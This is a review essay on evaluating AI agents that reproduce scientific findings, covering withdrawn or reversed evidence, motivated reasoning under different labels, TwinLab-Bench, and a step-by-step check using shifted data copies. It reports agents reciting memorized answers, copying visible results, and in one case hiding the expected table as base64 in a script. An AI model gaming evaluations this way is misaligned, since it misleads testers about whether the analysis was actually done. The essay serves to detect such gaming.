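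Another partial fix is to add the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer". The Claude agents never chose it with the original data but chose it in 57% of withdrawal runs, and their credit after withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%. Sonnet 5, for example, had answered a question about a missing gene from memory, calling its answer "a low-confidence extrapolation", but declined to answer when the new option was available. The option made less difference after a flip because the flipped data do support an answer. The share of credit for the old answer fell only from 30% to 21%.

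Asking agents whether the data support their answer can also help identify runs that kept the old answer. When the evidence was reversed, agents reported full support in 84% of the runs that followed the data, compared with 13% of the runs that kept the old answer. But these agents had no particular reason to conceal a problem, so the question may work less well when agents are under pressure to match a paper.

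On GeneBench-Pro, the grader had the opposite problem, because it gave no credit to answers that changed correctly with the data but fell outside the tolerance. In one problem, swapping two groups should change the answer from 2.40 to −2.40. Opus 5.5 answered 1.87 before the swap and −1.87 after it, and scored zero both times. Zhang and Li therefore also applied the expected change to the agent's earlier answer and compared the result with its new one. Like the slope in the LaLonde test, this comparison shows whether an answer responds to the data but not whether it is accurate.

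### When known biology should override the data

A biologist who found PAX7, a marker of muscle stem cells, in place of PECAM1 might reasonably suspect an error in the file, and here would be correct, because Zhang and Li had swapped the values. On the retina question, Sonnet 5 found RHO about 70 times as active in cones as in rods, wrote that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated", and answered rods based on "known biology". It was correct that the data had a problem, and it disclosed why it was disregarding them.

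Labelling errors are common in real gene-expression data. *Whose sample is it anyway?* (Toker et al., 2016) compared the recorded sex of 4,160 human samples with the activity of XIST, which is normally active only in female samples, and of two genes on the Y chromosome. About 2% of the samples had the wrong label, and 46% of the 70 studies contained at least one such sample. A larger analysis, *Large-scale labeling and assessment of sex bias in publicly available expression data* (2021), also estimated that 2% of human samples were mislabelled, and that 52% of human studies were affected. In these cases, what is known about these genes is more reliable than the label.

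But a surprising result can also be real. *Reproducible autosomal gene expression changes with loss of typical X and Y* (2025) reports active XIST in 82 tumour samples from men, which looks like a labelling error. Of these samples, 62 were testicular germ cell tumours, in which the gene can become active. An analyst who changed the recorded sex of those patients would have removed a real feature of the disease from the data.

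Zhang and Li answer the objection that agents were right to distrust the flipped data in two ways. First, in most runs that kept the old answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict, so it did not present its choice as a judgement that the data were faulty. Second, agents followed the flipped data only slightly more often when the flip was biologically ordinary, such as a change in cell-type proportions (67%), than they did across all flips (61%).

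The results for individual questions weaken the second reply. Seven questions were about proportions, and Zhang and Li acknowledge that two allow another defensible analysis. The Claude agents followed the flip in every run on four of the other five questions and in no run on the fifth, an average of 80%. They averaged 58% on the 11 questions about gene activity. So the agents may have followed ordinary-looking changes considerably more often than surprising ones, although five questions are too few to be confident.

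Whether the agent should override the data also depends on the question. A doctor who wants to know which gene marks endothelial cells should get PECAM1, regardless of what one odd file contains. But if a tester wants to know what the supplied file shows, the right answer after the swap is PAX7, with a warning that the gene labels may be wrong. The purpose of a reproduction check is to find out what the file shows, so the instructions should require the agent to report the result from the data separately from any doubts about the data.

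The agent should also have evidence of an error beyond the result being unexpected. In *scBench-Long*, Diks, Yang and colleagues (2026) swapped the labels for single cells and cells found in tumour clusters in melanoma data, leaving the rest of the data unchanged. Many models changed the result back to the expected biology, or followed the data only partly and then overgeneralized. An agent that had found the swap by checking the labels against the measurements would have had a good reason to undo it. Zhang and Li object that agents in their own test looked for errors only when a result contradicted the expected answer.

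An agent can be sceptical of a claim in its instructions and still fail to check its own assumptions. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), the prompt contained a false claim about particle physics, and all five agents rejected it when the data contradicted it. One of the five then defended its own choice of measurement with an explanation that its data also contradicted.

### Multiple choice and a small sample

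Zhang and Li built and checked every edit by hand, so they tested only 18 questions, and the uncertainty is large. For Opus 5.5, the 95% interval for the share of runs that follow the reversed evidence is 39% to 80%. More runs on the same questions would narrow it only slightly, because most of the variation is between questions.

The multiple-choice format also limits how far the results apply to other reproduction checks. The options remind the agent of the right answer and let it eliminate wrong ones, and a random guess has a 25% chance of success. An agent that has to report a coefficient to three decimals has none of these advantages. In SocSci-Repro-Bench, agents without the paper invented no answers to the impossible tasks. The 77% figure is therefore a reason to be cautious about multiple-choice questions on well-known biology, but it is a poor estimate of how often agents would recall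 an obscure number.

### The same numbers under different labels

In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) kept the numbers fixed and changed only what they were said to represent. In the medical experiment, agents received 20,000 invented health records and had to decide whether an exposure increases the risk of throat cancer. Yang labelled the exposure as regular alcohol use, COVID-19 vaccination or simply "exposure X". When asked beforehand, all four agents rated alcohol as the most likely cause and vaccination as the least likely, so the alcohol label matched their prior beliefs, the vaccination label contradicted them, and "exposure X" was neutral.

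The exposure was harmful in one dataset and had no effect in another. Both datasets also included doctor's visits and medication recorded after the exposure, which a correct analysis leaves out. Adjusting for them hides much of the real effect in the first dataset and creates a false one in the second. The table shows how much more often agents concluded that the exposure was harmful when it was labeled alcohol than when it was labeled vaccination.

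| Agent | Harmful exposure | Exposure with no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 points | 24 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70 points | 44 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 88 points | 56 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no difference | 6 points |

When the exposure had no effect, the first three agents' results under the neutral label fell between those under the other two labels. GPT-5.6 Sol was much more consistent, and Yang found that it often chose the analysis by a fixed rule, regardless of the result. Across the 1,800 runs of the main experiments, which also covered election fraud and military forecasts, conclusions generally shifted towards the agents' prior beliefs, though GPT-5.6 Sol was again a partial exception.

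Some of this could be sensible, because someone who already has good evidence that alcohol causes throat cancer needs less new evidence to conclude that it does. But prior beliefs do not justify choosing a method for the answer it gives. In the data where the exposure is harmful, Opus 4.8 preferred the flawed adjustment in 66% of vaccination runs and 6% of alcohol runs, and GLM-5.2 preferred it in 72% and 40%. In the data where the exposure has no effect, the same adjustment makes it look harmful, and GLM-5.2 preferred the adjustment in 20% of alcohol runs and no vaccination runs.

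GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash favoured the adjustment for different exposures in the two sets of data, choosing it wherever it moved the result towards what they already believed. If they had chosen it because of some belief about how vaccination differs from alcohol, they should have favoured it for the same exposure in both. Yang regards this switch as suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents often reached opposing conclusions from the same data, but the researchers had assigned them opposing beliefs, whereas Yang's agents already held theirs.

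Because Yang invented the data, the agents had no published result to recall. New data can prevent a model from reciting an answer, but the model's general beliefs can still affect the analysis. Neutral labels, such as the hidden gene names in Zhang and Li's test, address that problem more directly, although they also remove information that an analyst may need.

More specific instructions helped too. In the harmful data, GLM-5.2 concluded in only 12% of runs that vaccination was harmful. The share rose to 28% when Yang specified that the agent should estimate the total effect of the exposure, and to 46% when the materials also made clear that the visits and medication came after the exposure. With the alcohol label, the agent reached the correct conclusion in every run under all three sets of instructions.

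## TwinLab-Bench: laboratory records with a changed hidden cause

In the tests on edited data, the agent already had the file it needed to answer the question, but in a laboratory it would first have to decide what to measure. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) includes that step in 52 tasks built from the records of real laboratories in the physical sciences, life sciences and engineering. The agent designs experiments, and a simulated laboratory returns the results. In one set of runs, Wan and Zhu changed the hidden cause of the problem but kept the agent's briefing word for word the same.

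### Radiocarbon dates that came out too old

One task comes from the Oxford Radiocarbon Accelerator Unit, which dates old bones. Living things take in a little radioactive carbon-14, which decays after they die, so a bone with less of it is older. In 2000 the laboratory began passing collagen, the bone protein it dates, through very fine filters to remove impurities. Two years later it dated bone of known age in a blind test, and most of the results were too old.

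Bronk Ramsey, Higham and colleagues (2004), in *Improvements to the Pretreatment of Bone at Oxford*, traced the error to the glycerol coating on the new filters. They had rinsed each filter three times, once more than the manufacturer advised, and had expected any remaining glycerol to contain modern carbon. But when they extracted and dated some, it appeared to be more than 35,000 years old. The rinses left about 20 to 50 micrograms of carbon on a filter. When they added an hour of ultrasound in water between rinses, they could no longer measure any.

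A small amount of old carbon raises a radiocarbon age substantially. The age is −8,033 × ln(F), where F is the sample's carbon-14 content relative to a modern standard. If a fraction x of the carbon contains no carbon-14, F falls to F(1 − x), and the age rises by −8,033 × ln(1 − x). For x = 0.015, the increase is about 121 years, however old the bone is. A fixed amount of glycerol makes up a larger share of a small sample, so small samples should be worst affected. Bronk Ramsey, Higham and Pearson found this pattern in *Bone Pre-treatment by Ultrafiltration* (2011), when they compared old and new dates for 216 samples. The average error was 120 years overall, 204 years for samples with less than 10 milligrams of collagen, and 55 years for those with more than 30.

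The laboratory's routine test could not have detected contamination by carbon that lacks carbon-14, so finding the cause required a different experiment. The routine test used bone so old that no carbon-14 remains, and adding more of this carbon does not change the bone's measured age.

### How the tasks work

Wan and Zhu split each laboratory's record at a cutoff. The agent receives the data, procedures and provisional conclusions from before the cutoff, and a grader compares its report with what the laboratory found later. In the radiocarbon task, the agent plays the new head of bone preparation in 2002. It has to explain an error, correct the procedure and decide what to do about 208 earlier dates.

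The tested agent can analyse the supplied files freely and search the web, with the original study blocked. To get a new measurement, it describes an experiment in ordinary language and spends part of a limited budget. A second agent acts as the laboratory. If the real laboratory ran that experiment, the second agent looks up the result. Otherwise it runs a calculator, a program that Wan and Zhu wrote from the laboratory's data to estimate results under similar conditions. The second agent has the true cause but is instructed to report only what an experiment would show. If the tested agent asks whether glycerol is to blame, the second agent replies that this needs a test.

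Wan and Zhu often split a key finding into two grading items, one for stating it correctly and one for reaching it from evidence that the agent obtained during the run. An agent that blamed glycerol without testing a filter could earn the first but not the second. Each task also has a few core items. A run passes if it earns full credit on all of them, and otherwise it scores 0 for the whole task.

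### What the agents could answer without experiments

Wan and Zhu first ran a closed-book probe. Claude Opus 5.5 named the source of nine tasks and recalled no conclusions, though it worked out the answer to two tasks from general knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2 named 16 sources, two of which it could have taken from the task text, and recalled one conclusion. Three other models each named one to four sources and recalled no conclusions.

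Recognizing a task's source did not seem to help the models. Opus 5.5 averaged 43.3 out of 100 on the nine tasks whose source it named and 43.2 on the 22 whose source it did not recognize. Fable 5.2 scored lower on tasks whose source it could name (49.0) than on the others (58.7).

These rates are far below the 83% that Claude models reached without data on the single-cell questions, probably in part because those questions were multiple-choice. Many of the TwinLab-Bench tasks also come from laboratory notebooks, whose contents other writers have little reason to repeat. Even so, finding no recalled conclusions in 52 tasks is consistent with a recall rate of up to about 6% on similar tasks, at 95% confidence.

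A closed-book probe can miss memories that the briefing would trigger. The zero-budget control tests for these by giving the agent the full briefing but refusing every experiment. Wan and Zhu ran it on the 33 tasks whose deciding data are not in the briefing, and neither Opus 5.5 nor DeepSeek-flash passed any. With the normal budget, DeepSeek-flash passed six of these tasks, and 28 were passed by at least one of the tested agents.

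The control is good evidence that an agent cannot pass these tasks from memory, but the grading rules may have guaranteed part of the result. An agent with no experiments cannot earn credit for evidence from experiments, even if it names the right cause. A tester could measure recall by scoring the conclusions separately. The control also leaves out 19 tasks, where the agent may be able to find the answer in the supplied files, as in an ordinary reproduction check.

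### A new cause behind the same briefing

Requiring evidence makes a remembered conclusion less useful, but an agent can still use its memory to choose which experiment to run. For example, an agent that remembers the Oxford study could test the filters for glycerol first and find it. It would then have the right conclusion and the evidence for it, without having shown much ability to track down an unknown cause.

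A tester can change the simulated laboratory so that the filters are clean and the old carbon comes from plastic tubes that arrived at the same time. The briefing can stay the same, because it describes only the symptoms.

| What the agent does | Old carbon from the filters | Old carbon from the tubes |
|---|---|---|
| Blames glycerol from memory and tests nothing | Right cause, no evidence | Wrong cause |
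| Remembers glycerol and tests the filters | Right cause, with evidence | Finds clean filters and has to keep looking |
| Doesn't remember the study and tests filters, tubes and water | Right cause, with evidence | Right cause, with evidence |

Wan and Zhu made 11 changes of this general kind, each based on a documented case of a similar problem. They changed only the calculator and the hidden answer, and confirmed that an expert's sequence of experiments still passed. Laboratories have met each of the new causes in practice, whereas a flipped dataset can look wrong to an agent that knows the field.

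The agent's conclusion matched the new cause in eight states. In a ninth, it matched only the direction, and in a tenth, it was consistent with the new cause but the agent had not verified it. Opus 5.5 failed the tasks for these last two states, though it earned more than half the points on each (6.5 of 10 and 8 of 15). Neither result suggests that it returned to the published conclusion, and no run mentioned the original study.

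Wan and Zhu excluded the eleventh state because the agent never ran an experiment that involved the changed part. That is reasonable if the aim is to see how agents respond to contrary evidence. But an agent that trusts its memory has less reason to run an experiment that would reveal the change, so excluding such runs could hide cases where the agent relied on memory. Counting the excluded state as a failure gives 8 out of 11 instead of 8 out of 10. The sample is small either way, and the 95% interval for 8 out of 10 is about 44% to 97%.

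A larger limitation is that Opus 5.5 did not recall the published conclusion of any task in the closed-book probe. The changed states therefore show that it followed its measurements when it had little memory of the published answer, but not what it would do if it firmly remembered a different one.

Tests with well-known scientific laws come closer to that situation. In *SciGame*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to find the formula behind a set of observations, which followed either a real law or an altered version of it. The task description was the same in both cases. With a fixed set of four observations, the models recovered the exact formula in 58.6% of runs on the real laws and in none on the altered versions. The researchers suggest that familiarity with the real laws keeps models from accepting the altered ones.

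Difficulty probably explains some of that drop, since four observations may be enough to confirm a law a model already knows but too few to identify a new one. Success also fell, from 21.3% to 8.9%, when Zhao and colleagues altered laws from papers published after the models' training cutoffs. Similarly, in a task from *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), all 14 models recovered the published form of the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to its concentration, but none recovered the full hidden law.

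### Relying on a simulated laboratory

A test with a changed cause is no more reliable than its simulated readings. When a language model simulated the laboratory from the task description alone, its answers deviated from the real record 41% of the time. This rate fell to 14% with the raw files and to 2% with the full system, which includes calculators. In the main runs, 76% of readings came from the record or from calculators fitted to the same laboratory's data.

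Wan and Zhu also withheld some of the recorded results for three laboratories and rebuilt the calculators without them. The median error was 0.74% for conditions between recorded ones and 2.47% for conditions outside their range. These checks compare the simulation with real results. When the tester changes the cause, the laboratory has no real results for the new situation, so nobody can check the altered readings this way.

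The radiocarbon task shows that an assumption can affect an agent's conclusion even when the hidden cause stays the same. Wan and Zhu replaced several estimates with equally plausible ones, including the amount of carbon left on a filter after ultrasound, and reran three agents. One agent had tested very small samples, where the reading depended entirely on the carbon estimate, and it changed its recommendation for bones with little collagen. The Oxford record doesn't show which estimate is right, because the amount of carbon was too small for the laboratory to measure. Across six tasks, replacing estimates in this way changed the pass or fail result in two of 12 comparable pairs of runs.

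The agent playing the laboratory can also reveal the answer. An audit of 7,808 replies found one that disclosed part of the hidden truth without the grader catching it, but that run scored 0.

Building the tasks takes much more work than editing a column of data. Wan and Zhu considered about 375 sources to get 52 tasks. Each task needed its own records, calculators and grading rules, and an expert's solution to run through the simulation. A changed state needs a new cause that fits everything in the briefing, a revised calculator and another run of the expert's solution. Running the finished benchmark is comparatively cheap. The simulated laboratory and grader cost about $55 for all 52 tasks, on top of $141 for Opus 5.5 or $424 for Fable 5.2.

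A fully invented world is easier to change. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), agents experiment on simulated particles to find a hidden force law. Every session opens with the same prompt, so a tester can replace the law without rewriting the instructions, but the readings don't come from a real laboratory.

### Little recall and many failures

Fable 5.2 had the best average score, 45.0 out of 100, followed by Opus 5.5 with 40.2. The other models scored between 5.4 and 31.7. A run that misses a core item scores 0, so Fable 5.2 probably earned nearly full marks on about 24 of the 52 tasks and 0 on the rest, rather than about half marks on each.

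The memory controls make it unlikely that agents passed by reciting published conclusions, so a pass is reasonably good evidence that the agent did the analysis. The controls don't measure how often an agent will succeed, and even the best agent failed more than half the time.

Wan and Zhu classified 16 runs in which Opus 5.5 scored 0 on tasks that needed experiments. In seven, it had adopted a plausible cause without testing it against the alternatives. In one task, a sugar test on oyster tissue gave readings about 30% too low. Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out, but it never tested the one-microlitre transfer of the sample itself, which delivered only about 70% of the intended amount. An agent can make this mistake without remembering any study, because general knowledge is enough to suggest a likely cause.

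On the radiocarbon task, Opus 5.5 tested the filter rinses and dated bone of known age, as it had planned, but still scored 0. It lost some points because its report recommended checking known-age bone every few batches, while the grading rules required a check with every batch. When rerun with twice the budget, it scored 95, though luck may have played a part because there was only one rerun. Wan and Zhu doubled the budget for all eight failed runs that had spent at least 90% of it, and only two then passed.

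## Designing a reproduction check

Each safeguard in the cases above prevents some of the ways a model could get a matching number, but not all of them. In the table, "trusted code" means code that the tester knows is correct, usually the original authors' own.

| Safeguard | What it rules out | What it misses | Cost | Code the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book probe | Targets that the model can readily state or guess | Memories that only the data would prompt | A few short queries | None |
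| Masking and separation | Copying from the paper | Recall, and any value the masking overlooks | Under $5 per paper for masking in ReplicationBench | None |
| Code audit | Hard-coding and special-casing that a reader can see | Hidden values, and settings that the agent chose for their result | Reading time, with false alarms | The agent's |
| Papers from after the cutoff | Recall from the main training data | Early drafts, later training and predictable results | A steady supply of new papers | None |
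| Impossible tasks | Borrowed numbers when there is nothing to compute | Borrowing on tasks that can be done | Low, since the tester can delete a file | None |
| Corrected papers | Recall or copying of the original error | Recall of the correction | High, because few papers qualify | Trusted code |
| Disguise | Recognition from names and labels | Recognition from the values | Low, but it can remove useful information | None |
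| Shifted copies | Reciting a number, or adjusting the analysis towards it | Errors of the same size in every copy | A full run for each copy | Trusted code |
| Withdrawn or reversed evidence | Conclusions that do not depend on the data | Elimination, if the tester only withdraws evidence | Edits made by hand, and a full run for each | Trusted code |

The safeguards mostly miss different cases, so they work well together. A tester who can do only one extra run should use a shifted copy of the data, because if the agent still gives the published answer, that run alone shows it is relying on memory.

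The check below is for a study whose main result is a number. The example is an invented study of 1,500 adults in which each extra hour of sleep is associated with a memory test score 0.40 points higher. The estimate comes from a linear regression that adjusts for age and education.

### Step 1: Choose the papers, numbers and tolerances

The tester needs studies with public data and trusted code, and should first run that code on the original data. Zhang and Li checked their single-cell questions this way and dropped one because the gene in the published answer was not in the files. Papers built with ShowYourWork are one source of suitable studies, because this framework regenerates a paper's results from the data when the authors compile the manuscript. Ye and colleagues used this framework to find the 11 papers in ReplicationBench-Plus.

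Most of the papers should be obscure, but at least one should be famous. If the model remembers none of the results, the check cannot show what the agent does when its memory and the data disagree. That was the main limitation of the changed laboratories in TwinLab-Bench.

A coefficient of 0.40 is easy to guess, so the tester should also ask for related numbers, such as the number of people in the regression. That number is the same in every shifted copy, so a wrong one points to a missed exclusion. The instructions should settle any choices the paper left open and state the units. Kohler and colleagues looked at coefficients that were far from the published values and found that most of the differences came from units, for example when a paper used dollars and its data used cents.

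The tolerance must allow for differences between sound analyses but stay well below the shifts, so that one answer cannot match two copies. In the example, the tester accepts an average within 0.05 of the target, and the smallest shift is 0.2. Pilot runs to measure how much the agent's answers vary should use an altered copy, because an agent that recites 0.40 on the original data would appear not to vary.

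### Step 2: Measure closed-book recall

Next, the tester asks the model for each target number in perhaps 20 separate sessions, with no data or tools. If none of the 20 answers is right, the tester can be 95% confident that the model produces that number less than 14% of the time with that prompt. A number that the model often gets right can serve as the famous target.

Ding and colleagues describe probes for memorized test data as noisy and contested, so a low rate on such a probe is no reason to skip the altered copies.

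### Step 3: Hide the results

The agent should get a description of the methods and a blank table, but not the paper. In early versions of their system, Kohler and colleagues let agents see the results, and the agents often copied them. The final version checks each table's description for numerals.

Blanks can also give information away. The system in *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* replaces each digit with a question mark, so an agent can tell that a hidden 15 has two digits. Using the same blank for every number is safer. After a failed attempt, that system also shows the agent which cells were right. This helps an agent write a working script, but in a reproduction check it would let the agent keep changing its analysis until the numbers matched.

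The tester can plant a value to find out whether an agent copies when it can. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) compares runs that receive a correct value with runs that receive a matched incorrect one. In the sleep study, a note in the folder could give the correct coefficient, 0.40, in some runs and an incorrect one, 0.55, in others. If the answers change with the note, the agent is copying. This comparison does not measure recall, because a model that has memorized 0.40 can report it with or without the note.

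### Step 4: Make the altered copies and confirm their answers

To shift the sleep coefficient by an amount d, the tester changes each person's score:

new score = old score + d × (hours of sleep − average hours of sleep)

Suppose d is 0.2 and the average is seven hours. Someone who sleeps nine hours gains 0.4 points, and someone who sleeps five loses 0.4. The sleep coefficient rises by exactly 0.2 in any linear regression that includes hours of sleep. The standard errors and the coefficients for age and education stay the same. Subtracting the average keeps the mean score unchanged, so an agent cannot detect the edit by comparing the mean with the one in the codebook.

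The tester has to make the same change wherever the score appears, including in totals and standardized versions, and delete any saved results. The tester should also run the original file through the same program as the copies.

The tester then runs the trusted code on every copy. With shifts of −0.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, it should return 0.00, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.80. If it returns 0.57 instead of 0.60, the edit has affected another part of the analysis, perhaps a step in the authors' code that caps the highest 1% of scores. The tester can accept 0.57 as the target or design a different edit.

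Round shifts keep the arithmetic simple here, but a real check should use irregular ones, such as −0.37 and 0.23. A shift of −0.4 makes the right answer zero, which an agent could reach by guessing that sleep has no effect.

### Step 5: Set the decision rule

The tester should write down what counts as passing before any scored run. Wan and Zhu froze their grading rules before looking at their final runs. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether agents discriminate, fixed its statistical plan before the data for its current version existed. For the sleep study, the rule could have four parts:

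- The average answer on the original data is within 0.05 of 0.40.
- The slope of the answers against the shifts is between 0.9 and 1.1.
- No run on a shifted copy returns 0.40.
- The agent's saved script gives the right change on a copy that the agent never saw.

The rule should also cover runs that give no answer, and it should count every run. Ye and colleagues found that an agent's best result from several attempts was much better than its average, so a tester who reran failures and kept the successes would overstate the agent's reliability.

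### Step 6: Run the agent, then its saved script

Every run needs a new session with no trace of other runs. Zhang and Li gave each run a randomly named folder containing only that run's files, and switched off web access, user settings and stored memories. They used the same prompt for every version of the data.

The tester should install the necessary software beforehand rather than let the agent install packages, because some packages include well-known datasets. The agents in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* could install packages. Attacking the setup before relying on it is also worthwhile. On four tasks, Wan and Zhu told Claude Opus 5.5 that the laboratory was a simulation and that the model could exploit any weakness. Their safeguards blocked all nine attempts.

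After the runs, the tester checks the script behind one of the original answers for stored answers and special cases. The tester runs it, without the agent or a network connection, on a new copy of the data with a different shift and layout. If the script returned 0.42 on the original data and the new shift is 0.13, it should now return 0.55. The tester can require an exact change because a regression script gives the same result every time on the same data unless it uses random numbers.

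An audit can then look for the cause of any failure. *TestJack* (2026), which audits coding benchmarks, compares every literal number and string in a program with the expected answers. A person judges each match, because a match on a value such as 0 is usually harmless. *TestJack* also looks for code that checks whether it is running inside a test.

Searching a script for literal values can miss disguised ones. During development of the table-reproduction system, one agent converted the expected table to base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits, and had its script decode the string at run time. Rerunning that script on shifted data would expose the trick, because the decoded numbers would not change.

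### How much twenty runs can show

Suppose the tester runs the agent four times on the original data and four times on each of the four shifted copies. Pilot runs show that its answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error of the slope is that figure divided by the square root of the sum of the squared shifts:

0.05 / √(4 × (0.16 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.04 + 0.16)) = 0.05 / √1.6 ≈ 0.04

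The acceptable range of 0.9 to 1.1 therefore extends about 2.5 standard errors on each side of 1. A sound agent would pass the first two parts of the rule about 94% of the time. An agent that computes the right answer but moves it a fifth of the way back towards 0.40 would have a slope of 0.8, five standard errors below 1.

Occasional recitation is harder to detect. If an agent recites 0.40 in a proportion p of its runs, the chance that none of the 16 shifted runs returns it is (1 − p)^16. That chance is 5% when p is about 17%. So if no run returns 0.40, the tester can be 95% confident only that the agent recites less than 17% of the time. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 shifted runs. (The original runs cannot help, because 0.40 is the right answer there.)

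A slope of 1.00 with a standard error of 0.04 does not justify a tighter limit of about 7% on how often the agent recites, because the standard error assumes small, regular variation and recitation produces rare, large errors. An agent that recites in 10% of its runs has a 19% chance of not reciting in any of the 16, and its slope would then be close to 1. Recitation is also easier to detect in the individual answers than in the slope. One recitation on a copy with a shift of 0.2 lowers the slope by only 0.025, but the recited answer of 0.40 is four standard deviations from the correct 0.60.

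These calculations assume that the runs are independent. Separate sessions prevent one run from influencing the next, but runs on the same copy can still share a mistake. For example, the agent may mistake negative scores for errors and delete them in every run on the copy that contains them. If the four runs on each copy always had the same error, there would be only five independent results, and the standard error of the slope would be 0.08.

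The 16 runs also involve only one number from one paper, so they put an upper bound only on how often this model recites that number under that prompt. To learn how often it recites published results in general, one shifted run on each of 59 papers would be far more useful than 59 runs on one paper.

The 17% limit is also not the same as r, the term in the likelihood ratio for the chance that the agent reports the published value when its analysis has failed. If the analysis failed in only four of the 16 runs and none of those four returned 0.40, r could still be as high as 53%. The tester could measure r more directly by giving the agent an impossible task, such as the sleep study with the column for hours of sleep deleted.

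The 20 runs would cost $9 at the table-reproduction system's average of $0.45 per task, and each would take about 48 minutes. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how many runs a conclusion needs. The researchers had OpenAI's Codex answer yes-or-no questions about 11 datasets, 100 times on each real dataset and 100 times on a copy with every column shuffled. Most of their verdicts settled within five runs, but the three closest cases needed far more.

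An agent's estimate of an answer's stability does not replace repeated runs. Rewolinski and colleagues had a second agent read each analysis and estimate how often a rerun would give a more positive answer. Its estimates had a correlation with the actual rate of 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data.

### Four possible outcomes

The table shows invented average answers for each combination of matching the published value and tracking the shifts.

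| Outcome | Shift −0.4 | Shift −0.2 | Original | Shift 0.2 | Shift 0.4 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Matches and tracks | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Matches but does not track | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Tracks but misses | −0.15 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.09 | −0.04 |

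An agent that matches the published result, and whose answers change correctly when the data is changed, has almost certainly computed them from the data by a method that agrees with the published one. But the check covers only one kind of analysis, and an agent that handles a linear regression well may fail on survival data.

If the agent matches the original but does not track the shifts, the tester should look at its wrong answers. Answers close to 0.40 on every copy point to recall, copying or a stored value. Scattered answers suggest the edit confused the agent or broke its code, so the tester should fix the edit before drawing a conclusion.

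If an agent's answers track the expected ones but don't match them, the agent is using the data but analyzing it differently from the paper. The pattern of errors can help locate the difference. In the table, every answer is about 0.15 too low, as might happen if the agent left out a control variable. A units error of the kind Kohler and colleagues found would give an answer of 40 instead of 0.40 and a slope of 100. The agent may also be right and the published value wrong. Abram points out that automatic scoring penalizes an agent for finding such an error. The tester can settle the question by reading the trusted code as well as running it.

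If the agent's answer neither matches the published result nor tracks changes in the data, the tester has found a failure but learned little about recall, because the agent might still recite a result that it does know. The tester should check that the files load and that another analyst can follow the instructions.

Runs on the original data are worth including, even though they have almost no effect on the slope and the trusted code supplies the right answers for the altered copies. They help the tester interpret failures on those copies. An agent that fails only on altered copies could be reciting the published value or reacting to a bad edit, while one that also fails on the original probably cannot do the analysis. The original is also the only version whose answer comes from outside the tester's own work. If the tester has misunderstood the study, the mistake can affect the instructions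 and all the altered targets, and a mismatch with the published value may be the only sign of it.

For a yes-or-no conclusion, the method of Rewolinski and colleagues gives a similar set of four outcomes. The agent rates its answer from 0 for a strong no to 100 for a strong yes. The method then checks whether the average rating on the real data is reliably above 50, and whether the ratings on the real data differ enough from those on the shuffled data.

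Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both. On the remaining dataset, about class sizes in California, the agent averaged 55.8, slightly higher than the 53.5 on a mortgage dataset that passed. But its answers overlapped much more with those it gave on shuffled data, so the "yes" may have had little to do with the evidence. The agent still answered yes in at least one run on each of the six datasets that failed a check. Rewolinski and colleagues inspected some of the positive answers on shuffled data and found that the agent had misread statistical significance or relied on whichever test gave the lowest p-value.

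### Edits that spoil the test

An edit can make the data look wrong. If the memory test gives only whole-number scores from 0 to 30, scores of 17.4 and 31 are impossible. A careful agent might round the first and delete the second, which would change the answer. It might also treat the data as faulty and report the answer it expected, as some agents did with Zhang and Li's swapped genes. A tester should read the agent's report before counting such an answer as recall.

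If scores are whole numbers, the tester can change some people's scores by a full point instead of everyone's by a fraction. To raise the coefficient by 0.2, the tester would give someone who sleeps nine hours a 40% chance of gaining a point and someone who sleeps five hours a 40% chance of losing one. Scores can't go below 0 or above 30, so some of these changes may be impossible, and the coefficient will not change by exactly 0.2. The tester can get the exact target by running the trusted code on the changed data.

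A simple shift does not work for some analyses. If the study used the logarithm of the score, adding points to the score would change the coefficient by an unpredictable amount, so the tester should add the shift to the logarithm instead. Logistic regression needs outcomes of 0 or 1, so the tester has to change some people's outcomes and recompute the answer. A shift also causes problems if the study used the score for a second purpose. For example, if the study excluded everyone who scored below 10, the shift would push some people across that cutoff and change the sample.

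An edit can also create a second reasonable answer. Two of Zhang and Li's questions allowed another defensible analysis, and excluding them raised the share of runs that followed reversed evidence from 61% to 65%. To find such cases in advance, the tester can ask a colleague who does not know the target to analyse one altered copy.

### Keeping altered copies private

Once an altered copy and its answer are online, a model can memorize that 0.60 belongs to one version and 0.80 to another, then produce a slope of 1 by reciting the matching number for each. Ding and colleagues cite GSM1k, a newly written counterpart to a public set of school math problems, on which accuracy fell by up to 8%.

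An agent with web access can look up the published answer even if the model has not memorized it. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of leak: search results whose addresses name the benchmark, pages that contain the question, and pages that give the answer. Because Wan and Zhu have released their tasks, they block searches for the benchmark and task names.

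Zhang and Li recommend that benchmarks include a withdrawn and a reversed version of every question. That would make good testing much easier, but the versions would gradually lose their value if they were public. As a compromise, AgentFairBench has a public part for development and a private part for evaluation. Both contain a canary, a distinctive string that helps reveal whether the text has entered a model's training data. A third party can audit the private part without seeing it.

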